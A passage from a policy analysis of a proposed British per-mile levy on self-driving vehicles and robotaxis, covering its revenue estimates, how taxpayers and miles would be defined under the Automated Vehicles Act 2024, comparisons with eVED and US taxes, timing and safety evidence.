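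The main drawback is that passengers might not know the price in advance. Robotaxis largely avoid this because the app can include the charge in the fare it quotes. Ministers could also start with two or three rates for each area, like peak and off-peak rail tickets, and add more later.

### Whether there would be enough miles

At 88 pence a mile, the levy would have to apply to 53.4 billion miles a year to raise £47 billion. The IFS's *The road ahead for motoring taxes?* quotes an estimate that traffic in the UK would grow from about 321 billion vehicle miles in 2010 to about 396 billion by 2030, but it has grown much more slowly. Vehicles in Great Britain now drive about 335 billion miles a year, of which cars drive about 250 billion. Raising £47 billion would therefore require self-driving vehicles to drive the equivalent of 16 per cent of all traffic, or 21 per cent of car traffic.

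That is possible by 2050. Green Alliance (2024), an environmental think tank, cites a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey for Europe and North America. McKinsey expects cars with advanced automation, in which humans drive only as a fallback, to make up 17 to 57 per cent of sales by 2035. If the share then stayed the same, roughly 17 to 57 per cent of cars on the road would have the technology by 2050, because most older cars would be gone.

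Not all of their miles would be self-driving, though. If half were, and total car mileage didn't change, the cars would drive themselves 21 to 71 billion miles a year. At 88 pence a mile, the levy would raise between £19 billion and £63 billion. The Centre's figure falls within this range, but this is only weak support for it because the range is so wide.

Today's industry is tiny by comparison. Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California* shows that robotaxis carried passengers for nearly five million miles in September 2025. With empty miles included, that is a rate of about 107 million miles a year, and the levy would need 500 times as many. Even if Britain reached California's 2025 mileage by the end of this year, which it won't, its self-driving mileage would have to grow by about 30 per cent a year until 2050. Waymo's mileage in California grew by 15 per cent a month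 during the period that Abdelhalim studied, but no company can keep that up for long.

### Most of the money would have to come from ordinary motorists

If robotaxis only replaced today's taxis and private hire cars, the levy would raise far less than the Centre's estimate of £47 billion. England has 417,000 drivers of these vehicles. If they work 60 per cent of a full-time week on average, and full-time drivers cover 25,000 miles a year, they drive about 6.3 billion miles, on which the levy would raise £5.5 billion. Nearly nine tenths of the miles behind the Centre's estimate would have to come from other kinds of travel.

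If robotaxis drove all 53.4 billion miles, Britain would need about 730,000 of them, each covering 200 miles a day. If each did the work of two full-time drivers, together they would do the work of 1.5 million. Most of their passengers would therefore be people who now drive themselves or use public transport, or who would not otherwise have travelled.

Alternatively, 7.6 million people could each own a self-driving car and travel 7,000 miles a year in it. Each would owe £6,160 a year, which might deter many of them from buying one.

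If the levy applied only when the car was driving itself, owners might also avoid it by taking over the driving. At 30 miles an hour, 88 pence a mile is £26.40 an hour, and few people would pay that much to read their email instead of driving. In a jam at five miles an hour, the levy would be only £4.40 an hour, so people would be most willing to use self-driving on the streets where an extra car does the most harm. Traffic would be the same whoever was driving, but the state would lose most of the levy's revenue from faster roads.

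The £47 billion revenue estimate is large compared with other forecasts. It is about ten times the £4.5 billion economic benefit by 2050 that Moran reports for self-driving ride-hailing, although private cars and lorries would also pay the levy. Connected Places Catapult's *A glimpse into the near-future of autonomous road transport* gives a forecast of £41.7 billion for the whole British market for connected and autonomous vehicles in 2035, which is also less than the estimated revenue. These figures are not directly comparable with tax revenue, because one measures economic benefit and the other sales, and the market could grow a great deal between 2035 and 2050. But an industry of that size could hardly pay such a tax out of its profits, so most of the money would have to come from higher prices.

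### What happens when prices rise

How much the tax reduces demand depends on pass-through, the share of the tax that reaches customers as a higher price, and on price elasticity, the percentage change in demand when the price rises by 1 per cent. Andersen does not mention whether the Centre's revenue estimate allows for lost demand.

In an illustrative case, self-driving vehicles would drive 53.4 billion miles without the levy, at a price of £1.50 a mile. Full pass-through would raise the price to £2.38. If the elasticity of demand is −1 at every price, mileage would fall to 1.50/2.38, or 63%, of its original level. That would leave about 34 billion miles and revenue of about £30 billion, more than a third below the Centre's estimate.

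The table shows the results for other assumptions.

| | Elasticity of −0.5 | Elasticity of −1 | Elasticity of −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the levy passed on | 47 billion miles, £41 billion | 41 billion miles, £36 billion | 36 billion miles, £32 billion |
| All of the levy passed on | 42 billion miles, £37 billion | 34 billion miles, £30 billion | 27 billion miles, £24 billion |

The lower row is more likely in the long run, since companies that couldn't cover the levy would leave the market. The elasticity is harder to guess. It should be fairly high where people can easily take a bus or drive themselves, and lower where they have no alternative.

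These figures add the levy only once to the price of each passenger mile. With 40 per cent of miles empty, passing the full levy on to passengers would add £1.47 to that price rather than 88 pence. At an elasticity of −1, total mileage would fall to 27 billion and revenue to £24 billion.

The Centre may have already allowed for this, in which case 53.4 billion is the mileage after the price has risen. If so, under the assumptions that gave £30 billion, people would want about 85 billion miles of self-driving travel without the levy, equal to a quarter of all traffic in Great Britain today.

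The levy could succeed even if revenue fell. If it was meant to reduce congestion, some of the lost revenue would come from avoided trips that were not worth the delay they would have caused. But ministers could not count on both the full £47 billion and a large reduction in traffic.

### Inflation and other taxes

Andersen doesn't specify whether the £47 billion is in today's prices. With inflation of 2 per cent a year, £47 billion in 2050 would be worth £29 billion today. If the 88 pence is also in 2050 prices, it is equivalent to 55 pence today.

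The levy would then put off fewer passengers, because inflation would also have raised the untaxed price from £1.50 to £2.41. If passengers bore the full levy and their price elasticity of demand were −1, revenue would be £34 billion in 2050 prices, or about £21 billion in today's, ignoring empty miles. That is less than the £24 billion fuel duty raises now.

If the figures are in today's prices, ministers would have to raise the rate every year to keep up with inflation. The long freeze in fuel duty suggests they might not. A rate still at 88 pence in 2050 would have lost more than a third of its value.

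The net gain to the Treasury also depends on what happens to other taxes. Andersen does not say whether self-driving electric cars would pay eVED as well as the levy. If the levy replaced eVED at today's 3 pence a mile, the Treasury would lose £1.6 billion a year on 53.4 billion miles.

VAT would matter more. If robotaxi operators had to add 20 per cent VAT to the levy, as oil companies do with fuel duty, passengers would pay about £1.06 a mile rather than 88 pence, and demand would fall further. At an elasticity of −1, passengers would spend the same total on robotaxis as before, about £80 billion if robotaxis drove all the miles, so the VAT on their fares would not change. But about £30 billion of that spending would go to the state as the levy, leaving operators less for cars, staff and profits, and the Treasury would collect less tax on those.

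## Deciding who pays and how miles are counted

To collect the levy, the state would need a legal definition of a self-driving vehicle, someone to bill and a reliable count of the miles. All three are fairly easy for robotaxis, because a licensed company will have to oversee every journey and the cars already record where they go. Privately owned cars are harder. The system the government is building for its 3p tax on electric cars relies largely on owners' declarations, which are too weak a check for a charge nearly thirty times as high.

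### Which vehicles count as self-driving

Parliament could borrow a definition from the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to step in immediately. The transport secretary can authorise a single vehicle or a whole type that can travel autonomously safely and legally, and must list each authorisation in a public register.

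Each authorisation must also specify whether the self-driving feature needs a "user-in-charge", someone in a position to take over. The law firm CMS points out that a car with a "no-user-in-charge" feature could carry only passengers, only freight or nothing at all.

A levy could apply to every vehicle in the register, or only to those that carry passengers under an automated passenger services permit. The table shows how each option would apply to four vehicles.

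| | Must somebody watch the road? | Taxed if the levy follows permits | Taxed if the levy follows the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | No | Yes | Yes, once it has been authorised |
| Private car that drives itself only on motorways | Not on motorways | No | Yes, on motorways |
| Tesla that its owner must supervise | Yes | No | No |
| Driverless delivery van | No | No | Yes |

The register is the better basis, but a levy on authorised vehicles alone could miss the first robotaxis, which may run under permits before the authorisation scheme is in force. Parliament could close this gap by also taxing any vehicle that runs under a permit with nobody supervising it. The supervision condition is needed because permits can also cover trial vehicles with a safety driver on board.

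A car that can drive itself only on motorways is a self-driving vehicle for just part of a journey. Its authorisation will list the places and circumstances in which it can drive itself, and outside these it is an ordinary car.

The levy would not apply to the supervised Tesla unless regulators authorised it to drive without supervision. Carmakers might therefore prefer to sell systems that still require supervision so that their customers could avoid the levy, even though these cars would cause just as much traffic.

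Robotaxi operators would have a similar incentive. Paying somebody the minimum wage to supervise a car costs about £16 an hour, including holiday pay and National Insurance, or £256 for a 16-hour day. A robotaxi that drives 200 miles a day, as in the earlier example, would owe a levy of £176. Removing the supervisor would therefore save the operator £80 a day instead of £256. If the rate rose above £1.28 a mile, keeping somebody in the front seat would be cheaper.

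A self-driving delivery van needs no passenger permit because it carries no passengers. But it takes up road space and may replace a paid driver, so both of the Centre's main arguments apply to it.

### Who should get the bill

Several companies can be involved in one robotaxi ride. Uber takes the booking, Wayve supplies the software, and a third company might own the car. If the law didn't name one of them as the taxpayer, each could argue that another should pay.

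The licensed operator is the natural choice to pay the tax. Part 2 of the Act will make it a crime to use a vehicle on the road with nobody in a position to control it unless a licensed operator oversees the journey, so every legal driverless journey will have a company responsible for it. The licensing rules must aim to ensure that operators are of good financial standing, and an operator that could lose its licence has a strong reason to pay its taxes. Until licensing begins, the permit holder could pay instead.

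The same rule would work for a private car that drives with nobody in the driving seat. Suppose a car takes its owner to work and then drives home empty to avoid parking fees. An operator would have to oversee the trip home, and that operator could pay the levy and add it to the owner's subscription.

The remaining miles are those a car drives itself while its owner sits in the driving seat. The registered keeper, who receives the car's annual tax bill, is the obvious person to charge, but the state would have to collect the tax from millions of people if self-driving cars became common.

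The software company could collect the money instead. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which CMS expects will usually be the manufacturer or developer. This entity remains responsible for how the car drives after the sale, so it will probably stay in contact with the car and could count its self-driving miles. Fuel duty works similarly. Oil companies pay it when fuel leaves the refinery or depot, and drivers repay them at the pump.

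Taxing the companies rather than car owners would leave the Treasury with a few dozen taxpayers instead of millions, but the tax would depend on the companies' own mileage figures. A carmaker would also owe tax for years on cars it had already sold. If an owner stopped paying, the carmaker would need the right to switch off self-driving.

### Which miles should count

Empty miles should count in full, because an empty car takes up as much road as a full one.

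Whether to charge for human-driven miles is harder to decide. A family that drives 7,000 miles a year in the motorway car, 2,000 of them in self-driving mode, would pay £1,760 if the levy covered only the self-driving miles and £6,160 if it covered all 7,000. Charging for every mile would tax the family for owning the technology even when they weren't using it.

Charging only for self-driving miles requires a record of when the car was driving itself. The Act helps a little, because an authorisation must specify how each feature is engaged and disengaged. Ministers can also require the companies responsible for the cars to collect and share information. But owners could still reduce their bills by driving the cars themselves.

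For cars without a user-in-charge, the Act has a broader concept that would suit a tax, the "no-user-in-charge journey". This includes any journey by a vehicle with a no-user-in-charge feature during which the feature is engaged at some point, or nobody inside the car is controlling it. If the levy covered the whole of every such journey, an operator couldn't avoid it by having staff steer the car remotely. A mechanic could still drive a robotaxi to a garage with the feature switched off without owing the levy.

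### How the electric car tax will work

The nearest British model is eVED, the planned tax on electric cars. Fully electric cars will pay 3 pence a mile from 1 April 2028, half what petrol drivers typically pay in fuel duty, and plug-in hybrids will pay 1.5 pence. According to the policy paper *Electric Vehicle Excise Duty (eVED)* (2026), the rates will rise with inflation from 2029-30. The paper forecasts that the tax will affect about 5.6 million vehicles and raise £1.1 billion in its first year, and that it will raise almost £1.9 billion in 2030-31.

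The Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) will collect eVED together with vehicle excise duty. When keepers renew the duty, they will read the car's odometer and estimate their mileage for the coming year. They can pay in one, two or twelve instalments.

Someone who expects to drive 5,000 miles in a year will pay £150. If the driver realises halfway through the year that the total will be 7,000, they can pay another £60. If the car covers only 4,000, the driver gets a credit of 1,000 miles for the following year. The credit stays with the car if the owner sells it. At first, cash refunds will mostly be for people in unexpected financial difficulty who are owed more than £100.

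Garages will check the declared mileage at the MOT, the annual roadworthiness test, which a new car first needs after three years (four in Northern Ireland). The government had proposed extra checks before then. It dropped them after a consultation in which many respondents worried about the cost and the pressure on garages, according to *The introduction of Electric Vehicle Excise Duty (eVED)* (2026). The consultation received 5,133 responses, 92 per cent of them from individuals. DVLA will still be able to order a check if it suspects fraud.

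The government made several other decisions in its response:

- Vans, buses, coaches and lorries will not pay at first, because fewer of them are electric.
- Rental and leasing companies may use estimated odometer readings, and fleets will be able to license and pay for many cars at once.
- A working odometer will become a legal requirement, and tampering with one will become an offence.
- Miles driven abroad will count. They make up about 2 per cent of car mileage, and checking them would mean tracking where people drive.
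- Drivers may choose to let their car report its mileage automatically, but nobody will have to.

In *Introduction of Electric Vehicle Excise Duty (eVED)* (2026), the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales recommended a more automated, "set and forget" system, with secure data links for commercial fleets. The government now plans such links for companies that license many vehicles.

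### Why odometer readings would not be enough

An electric robotaxi would apparently owe eVED too, since the tax covers all UK-registered electric cars except a few special types, such as hearses. At 73,000 miles a year, it would pay £2,190 in eVED and about £64,000 for the levy.

The levy's higher rate would make odometer fraud more profitable. Taking 5,000 miles off an odometer would save £150 in eVED but £4,400 on a levy of 88 pence a mile. A tampering device that costs a few hundred pounds would be a poor investment for avoiding eVED but a very good one for avoiding the levy.

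Late mileage checks would be another problem. If robotaxis followed the usual rule for new cars, each would drive about 219,000 miles before its first MOT. About £193,000 of levy per car would then depend on the operator's own figures, and some cars would leave service before anyone checked their mileage. The special rules for fleets would be an even bigger problem. If a company with 100 robotaxis were allowed to use estimates and set them 10 per cent too low, it would underpay by about £640,000 a year.

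Odometers also show only the total distance, not whether a person or the software was driving, or whether the car was on the Euston Road or a country lane. A levy that varied by place and time would need more data.

### What a robotaxi already records

Robotaxis have to track their location to drive, and their operators need that data to send them to the next passenger. Collecting it would therefore require little new equipment. To collect location data from all cars in Britain, the government would have to fit devices to older vehicles or exclude them.

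The government has ruled out basing eVED on where people drive, to protect their privacy. The concern is reasonable, because a year of location data from a private car can show where its owner lives, worships, sees a doctor and spends the night. Robotaxi records carry a similar risk for passengers. In 2014 New York released data on 173 million taxi trips with the licence numbers scrambled. A software developer quickly unscrambled them, and others then used photographs of celebrities getting into taxis to work out where the celebrities went and what they paid.

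The tax authority would need only the number of miles each car drove per day in each charging zone, split into peak and off-peak hours. Each operator could report these totals. A report might show that a car drove 40 miles in central London at peak times and 160 miles elsewhere. Auditors could ask to see the full records for a small sample of days and then delete them.

Operators could still under-report their mileage. Comparing their reports with odometer readings, VAT returns and the depots' electricity use would help detect this. For example, if a company reported 100 miles a day per car but used enough electricity for 200, it may have under-reported.

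Regulations that require licensed operators to share data must specify the purpose, so ministers would have to plan for the levy when writing them. Under the permit scheme, it is an offence to use shared data for another purpose unless the company agrees or the law allows it. If the government collected mileage data only to study safety or congestion, it might need new legal authority to use that data to calculate tax. The Act also makes it an offence to give false information only if the information matters for safety, so the levy would need its own penalties.

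For private cars, the best compromise might be to copy the optional part of eVED. Owners who let the car report its self-driving miles, but not its location, would pay for those miles alone. Those who refused could pay for a fixed share of all their miles, perhaps half. This would protect privacy, but drivers who used self-driving for more than that share of their miles would pay less by refusing.

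### National and local charging powers

Only Parliament can create a new national tax. The government is introducing eVED by amending the Vehicle Excise and Registration Act 1994, and it could add the levy to the same law. It couldn't raise the money through permit fees, because the Automated Vehicles Act links the fees for granting or renewing a permit to the cost of running the permit scheme.

Cities already have some powers to charge for road use. The Greater London Authority Act 1999 gives Transport for London this power, which it uses for the congestion charge. It could in principle create a separate charge for robotaxis and vary it by time, place and distance. The Transport Act 2000 gives similar powers to local authorities elsewhere in England. Durham used them in 2002 to charge drivers entering its historic centre, and Birmingham and Bristol later used them to charge the most polluting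 vehicles.

A local charge would suit the congestion argument but would be less useful for the Centre's other aims. Authorities must generally spend the proceeds on transport, so London couldn't easily use the money for grants to drivers, and private hire drivers in towns without a charge would get nothing. None of the money would replace the Treasury's fuel duty revenue.

Road charging is also politically difficult. Voters in Greater Manchester rejected a congestion charge by nearly four to one in 2008, and Burnham, as the region's mayor, later dropped a plan to charge polluting vehicles there. Khan ruled out charging London's drivers by the mile in 2023. However, a charge for robotaxis alone would affect far fewer people.

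The October 2026 Budget offered mayors new sources of money, including a share of business rates and income tax, as Wright reports. The government is also considering a "bespoke approach" for London. The Treasury could give mayors a share of a national levy too, and cities could use the same mileage reports to charge extra on their busiest roads.

### Transport for London's single chance to object

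Transport for London has six weeks to decide whether to consent to a robotaxi permit after the government asks in writing. If it doesn't reply in that time, or if it refuses without giving written reasons, it counts as having agreed.

Transport for London can't add conditions later because it does not issue the permit and has, in the words of its strategy director, Christine Calderato, "no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street", Wright reports. Permits expire, but the Act requires local consent before the government grants a permit and leaves renewals to later regulations, so Transport for London may not get another chance to set conditions when a permit is renewed.

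It does have some room to bargain beforehand. Wright expects its forthcoming guidance for applicants to cover issues like the number of cars and where they may operate. It could also ask companies to agree to share their mileage data, which would help with any later levy.

Transport for London would take a legal risk if it asked robotaxi companies for money. After the First World War, the official in charge of Britain's food supply let a dairy company buy milk on condition that it paid twopence a gallon. The company agreed but later refused to pay, and the House of Lords ruled in 1922 that the charge was unlawful because Parliament had not authorised it. A robotaxi company that had promised to pay Transport for London per mile might make the same argument.

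The London Assembly Transport Committee wants Transport for London to take over the permits when the full regulations take effect in 2027. EconoTimes reports that the committee regards the current permits as an interim arrangement for small trials. Russell, the committee's chair, said in *Ministers urged to give TfL final say on driverless taxis* that the government appeared to have "stepped in on London's devolved powers".

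This would make a levy easier to enforce, because Transport for London could withdraw the permit of a company that hid its mileage. But the power to issue permits doesn't include a power to tax, so to charge more than the cost of licensing, Transport for London would still have to use its road-charging powers or get new powers from Parliament.

### Taxes on self-driving vehicles in the United States

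San Francisco has taxed app-based rides since January 2020, including driverless ones. The rate is 3.25 per cent of the fare, or 1.5 per cent if strangers share the car. Until the end of 2024, the lower rate also applied to rides in electric cars, including Waymo's. At 3.25 per cent, the tax on a £12 fare would be 39 pence, compared with £7.33 for the proposed levy on a typical trip, including empty miles.

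The city expected to raise $30 million to $35 million a year for public transport and safer streets. Early receipts were well below that because the pandemic emptied the city within weeks. The robotaxi share of the money is hard to determine because the same tax applies to rides with human drivers.

San Francisco needed California's permission to hold a vote on the tax, and then needed two thirds of voters to support it. Just under 68 per cent did. In 2024 a majority voted for a further tax on ride-hailing and driverless car companies, but it never took effect because a rival measure that won more votes cancelled it.

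Nevada charges 3 per cent of the fare on taxi and ride-hailing trips and extended the tax to driverless services in 2017, long before they were common. The tax raises tens of millions of dollars a year, nearly all of it so far from rides with human drivers. Because the rate is the same with or without a driver, operators have no tax reason to choose one over the other.

A tax on fares also misses free rides. When Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, opened its service in Las Vegas in September 2025, it charged no fares. The 3 per cent fare tax therefore raised nothing from its rides, although the cars were using some of the busiest streets in the state. A tax per mile would have covered them.

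In the 2010s Tennessee's legislature adopted a charge of 1 cent a mile on self-driving vehicles, or 2.6 cents for those with more than two axles, such as large lorries. The charge must have raised very little in its early years, when the state had no commercial robotaxis. Even 1,000 cars each driving 200 miles a day would raise $730,000 a year.

Tennessee's higher rate for large lorries makes more sense as a charge for road wear than for congestion, since an extra axle adds little to a traffic queue. At 1 cent a mile, companies would have little reason to falsify odometer readings, so the state could safely rely on their own returns. The Centre's rate is more than 100 times as high, so Britain would need independent mileage checks from the first day.

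## Deciding when to start, and answering the objections

Nevada and Tennessee taxed self-driving vehicles before they had many of them, and the Centre wants Britain to do the same. British history supports starting early but suggests that later increases will be hard to pass. A low rate would probably not keep robotaxi companies out of Britain, but 88 pence a mile might. There is fairly good evidence that one American company's robotaxis are safer than human drivers, but little evidence for other companies' robotaxis.

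### The case for taxing early

Andersen reports that the Centre wants the levy in place before self-driving cars are common enough for a tax on them to meet strong political resistance. Hardly any voters would notice it today. Wayve joined the Uber app in September with 12 cars, alongside 45,000 other licensed drivers (Kersley, 2026, *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*). If millions of people owned self-driving cars, each owner could face a bill of more than £6,000 a year.

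People also plan around taxes they know about. Someone might move an hour further from work because a self-driving car lets them sleep on the way. A levy introduced after the move would hurt them more than one they had allowed for when choosing the house.

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, made the same argument about electric cars in 2021. It warned that millions of people would buy them on the "implicit promise" of not being taxed, and that a new charge would then probably be "politically impossible". An analyst quoted in ICAEW's *Why UK motoring tax needs an overhaul* wanted action "before the status quo becomes too entrenched".

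The government has since tested that prediction. It announced eVED in the 2025 Budget, when Britain already had well over a million electric cars, and went ahead despite the industry's complaints. A late start is therefore possible, at least at 3 pence a mile, which costs someone who drives 7,000 miles £210 a year. This is weak evidence that a government could introduce a charge almost thirty times as high. No one has paid eVED yet, and O'Malley called pay-per-mile taxation "a massive political landmine" in *The battle over pay-per-mile road tax could destroy Keir Starmer's government*.

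An early levy would still face opposition from the companies that would pay it. They are few and well organised, and each can work out what it stands to lose. But taxi and private hire drivers have the most to gain from a compensation fund, and their numbers are at their highest now. If robotaxis take much of their work over the next fifteen years, fewer drivers will be left to campaign for the fund.

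### What British motorists have resisted

In 2005 ministers suggested a national road-pricing scheme with charges from 2 pence a mile on quiet roads to £1.34 on the busiest. By February 2007 about 1.8 million people had signed a petition against it on the Downing Street website. They objected to the tracking of every vehicle and argued that fuel duty already charged people more the further they drove. The government later dropped the national scheme.

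The petition supports the Centre's view that a charge on nearly every driver is close to hopeless. But the objection to tracking applies much less to robotaxis, because their operators already track them. Some of the resistance might therefore never appear, no matter how late the levy came.

Fuel duty is a better test of an early start, because Britain first taxed petrol in 1909, when few people owned a car. It has done so ever since, apart from a gap in the 1920s. Starting early seems to have helped the tax survive, but it did not protect the rate. From 1993 governments raised fuel duty faster than inflation every year, but they gave up the automatic increases in 1999. In September 2000 farmers and lorry drivers blockaded refineries over the price of fuel. No chancellor has raised the duty since 2011. The Tony Blair Institute describes an annual ritual in which the chancellor considers an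 increase, newspapers and motoring groups campaign against it, and the chancellor backs down.

An early levy could go the same way. The government might set it at 5 pence a mile, promise to raise it to 88 pence, and still be charging 5 pence in 2050.

London's congestion charge began in February 2003 at £5 a day. Ken Livingstone had promised it when he ran for mayor in 2000, and he won again in 2004. Although cars were not new, most voters never paid the charge, because more than four fifths of the people entering central London in the morning rush hour came by public transport. The charge has since risen to £18. A western extension into Kensington and Chelsea, where many more residents drove, lasted less than four years before Boris Johnson scrapped it. Whether the charge lasted depended on how many people paid it, which fits the Centre's argument.

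Electric cars used to enter the zone free. In 2018, when there were few of them, Transport for London announced that it would end the exemption in December 2025. It did so on time, although drivers had by then registered more than 100,000 vehicles for the exemption, and electric cars can still get a 25 per cent discount. Seven years' notice made it hard for anyone to say they had been misled. The University of Bath's *UK plans for pay-per-mile electric vehicle tax could make the system fairer* warns that a sudden charge on people who bought electric cars for their low running costs "could feel like a betrayal".

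### Whether the levy would keep companies away

Wayve says a special tax could penalise one of Britain's most promising industries. Andersen also reports opposition from the wider British technology sector, but names no other company. In June, before the Centre published its proposal, the business group BusinessLDN (2026) told the London Assembly that it wanted "a clear route to market that supports investment". A tax of unknown size would make that route less clear.

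The size of the effect depends on the tax rate. Suppose a company must spend £100 million on depots, mapping and safety approval before it can open in London, then runs 1,000 robotaxis. Each earns a profit of £30,000 a year and drives 73,000 miles, including miles without passengers. The table shows how long the company would take to recover the £100 million. In the last column, trips fall by about 1 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in fares, and the company runs fewer cars.

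| Levy per mile | If the company absorbs the levy | If passengers pay all of it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 10p | 4.4 years | 3.6 years |
| 88p | Never | 5.4 years |

A company that can choose between cities might still open in London if the levy were 10 pence, but at 88 pence it would probably go elsewhere first. O'Malley notes that Waymo expects to launch in Tokyo this year, and EconoTimes reports that it is aiming for Madrid in 2027.

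Even if the levy delayed a launch, it would give companies little reason to move abroad, because it would depend on where their cars drive. Wayve could not avoid it by moving its engineers to California, and Waymo would pay the same rate in London as Wayve.

The levy would also not apply to much of the income Wayve hopes to earn. Mercedes-Benz has signed a deal to put Wayve's software in its cars within two years (Lambert, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*). Wayve would earn licence fees on cars sold abroad, and those cars would not owe the British levy. If one in twenty cars with Wayve's software were sold in Britain, and the levy deterred half of those buyers, Wayve would lose 2.5 per cent of its licence fees.

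The indirect damage could be larger. Wayve may need a busy driverless service in Britain, its home market, to convince foreign carmakers that its software works. Policy@Manchester's *A future for autonomous vehicles in the UK* (2024) recommends building up a "homegrown" industry that relies less on American firms. A high levy would make building one harder by shrinking the British market while Waymo expanded in the United States and Baidu in China.

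Investors also dislike not knowing what the tax will be. Now that the Centre has brought the figure of 88 pence into public debate, a company planning a depot has to allow for the chance that a future chancellor adopts it. A law that fixed a low rate for the first five years could therefore make Britain more attractive than it is today. But companies would have to trust that the law would last, because a chancellor short of money might raise the rate early once they had built depots they couldn't move abroad.

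### A low rate, a rising rate or a later start

The government could pass the levy early without charging the full rate at once. The table compares four designs, using the middle-case London fleet of 9,000 robotaxis. It does not account for passengers put off by higher fares.

| Design | Annual revenue from 100 robotaxis in 2028 | Annual revenue from 9,000 robotaxis in 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| 88p from the start | £6.4 million | £578 million |
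| 10p throughout | £0.7 million | £66 million |
| 10p on the first 1,000 robotaxis, 50p on the rest | £0.7 million | £299 million |
| 88p, but only from 2032 | Nothing | £578 million |

Charging the full rate in 2028 would raise negligible revenue and do the most to discourage companies from opening. The case for starting early rests on politics and fair notice, and neither requires a high rate in the first few years.

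The Tony Blair Institute's *Looking beyond UK Budget 2024* (2024) set a precedent for a low rate by proposing a charge of 1 penny a mile for cars and vans. The institute's 2021 paper put the average congestion cost of driving at just over 13 pence a kilometre, or about 21 pence a mile, in 2020 prices. That figure would be a more natural target for a national average than 88 pence. However, a low rate may stay low, as fuel duty has.

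A rate that rises with the number of robotaxis would deal with this, because it would increase automatically as traffic grew. But if the higher rate applied to every car once a company had more than 1,000, the 1,001st would add about £29 million to its annual bill, so the company would stop at 1,000 or put the rest in a subsidiary. Ministers could avoid both problems by basing the rate on the total number of robotaxis in a city, whoever runs them. A newcomer would then pay more because its rivals already had large fleets, which is reasonable for a congestion charge, since its cars would join the same queues.

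The third option is to legislate now and charge later, as the government is doing with eVED. This gives companies and car buyers time to plan. But Parliament can repeal a tax before anyone has paid it, and a start date in 2032 gives the industry several years to lobby to delay it to 2035. Ministers have already put off the end of the fuel duty cut five times. The end of London's exemption for electric cars is a more encouraging example, though it affected far fewer people.

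Combining the three would probably work best. Robotaxi operators could pay a few pence a mile from the first driverless mile, so that the meters, tax returns and audits are in place while mistakes still do little harm. The law could set out in advance how the rate would rise with traffic. The tax could start later for privately owned cars, provided buyers were told the rates before they bought.

### The safety cost of delay

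If self-driving cars are much safer than human drivers, a levy that slows their spread will lead to more deaths. In 2025 road crashes in Great Britain killed 1,538 people and seriously injured almost 30,000. O'Malley argues that people die unnecessarily every day Britain fails to deploy a technology that could prevent some of these crashes.

Most of the evidence comes from Waymo. The company reports that, over 271 million miles, its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury, 93 per cent fewer crashes with pedestrians and 86 per cent fewer with cyclists than estimated for human drivers in the same American cities. Waymo chooses the comparison and has an interest in the result.

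Independent evidence supports the same conclusion. O'Malley cites the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, which found that Waymo's cars had "lower crash involvement rates than human drivers". Swiss Re, which insures insurance companies, examined claims over 25 million Waymo miles and found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Waymo employees helped to write that study, so it is only partly independent.

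The London Assembly's *How safe are robocabs?* reports that sceptics call such comparisons misleading and say the cars have not driven far enough. They are right that the distance is too short to compare deaths. British roads have about one death for every 218 million vehicle miles, so human drivers at that rate would have had only one or two fatal accidents over the whole distance in Waymo's data, and a small difference could easily be luck. Serious injuries are more common, at about one for every 11 million miles, or 24 over the same distance. If Waymo's figures are accurate, a reduction of 95 per cent is too large to be chance.

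It is less clear whether the result carries over to London. Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there, questioned the operators' safety claims in evidence to the London Assembly Transport Committee. The committee also heard about "disjointed interactions with emergency services", which crash statistics may not capture. Wolmar describes overtaking a test car in London that had stopped in a one-way street, apparently because it could not determine whether a car being parked was in its way.

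Waymo's record is also not good evidence about Wayve or Baidu, which use different software. In October 2023 California suspended Cruise, another American company, two and a half months after Cruise began commercial service in San Francisco. A human driver had hit a pedestrian, who then ended up under a Cruise car. According to Policy@Manchester, the suspension was understood to follow from Cruise's failure to cooperate with the investigation.

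London's trials will not quickly show whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. A fleet of 100 robotaxis would drive about 7.3 million miles a year. Even without a serious injury, it would take about four and a half years before anyone could be 95 per cent confident that the fleet was safer than the average British driver. Regulators will therefore also have to use data on near misses, sudden braking and minor collisions. O'Malley reports that Tesla's driver-assistance system has had only a handful of collisions over millions of miles in Europe, but drivers using it must watch the road, so its record is weak evidence about the safety of driverless cars.

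The benefit also depends on what robotaxis replace. The table gives estimates of how many serious injuries London's 9,000 robotaxis would prevent each year, based on the national injury rate. The last column shows the estimates if only half of Waymo's reduction carries over.

| What robotaxis replace | At Waymo's reported reduction | At half of that |
|---|---|---|
| Private hire cars with as many empty miles | 56 fewer | 28 fewer |
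| Cars that people drive themselves | 32 fewer | 4 fewer |

The second row is lower because the robotaxis' empty miles add two thirds to the distance driven, which cancels out much of the improvement per mile. If passengers came from buses instead, injuries could rise.

On the assumptions used above, the full levy could cut robotaxi trips by 38 per cent. Robotaxis would then prevent between 2 and 21 fewer injuries in London each year. The government can weigh this loss against the benefit of less traffic, because it values preventing a death at more than £2 million and preventing a serious injury at about £250,000. In the most favourable case, preventing deaths and serious injuries would make robotaxis worth about £20 million a year in safety, or 3 pence for each mile they drove. Preventing minor injuries and damage would add something to this. Safety is therefore a good reason to take a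 few pence off the levy, but not to drop a congestion charge on the busiest streets.

Taxation has had nothing to do with the delay so far. Kersley attributes the missed spring target to infighting at Transport for London, the limits of the technology and politics at City Hall.

### What the unions, the committee and the public want

GMB, one of the two main unions for private hire drivers, wants companies to roll out self-driving cars more slowly. The other, the App Drivers and Couriers Union, went further in July and asked Burnham, the incoming prime minister, to pause the plans for robotaxis in London. Its general secretary, Cristina-Georgiana Ioanitescu, wants independent evidence that the cars are "demonstrably safer than a professional human driver" before they carry paying passengers, Morning Star reports. That is a higher standard than being safer than the average motorist. The union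 also wants companies to report near misses openly and the law to protect drivers' livelihoods.

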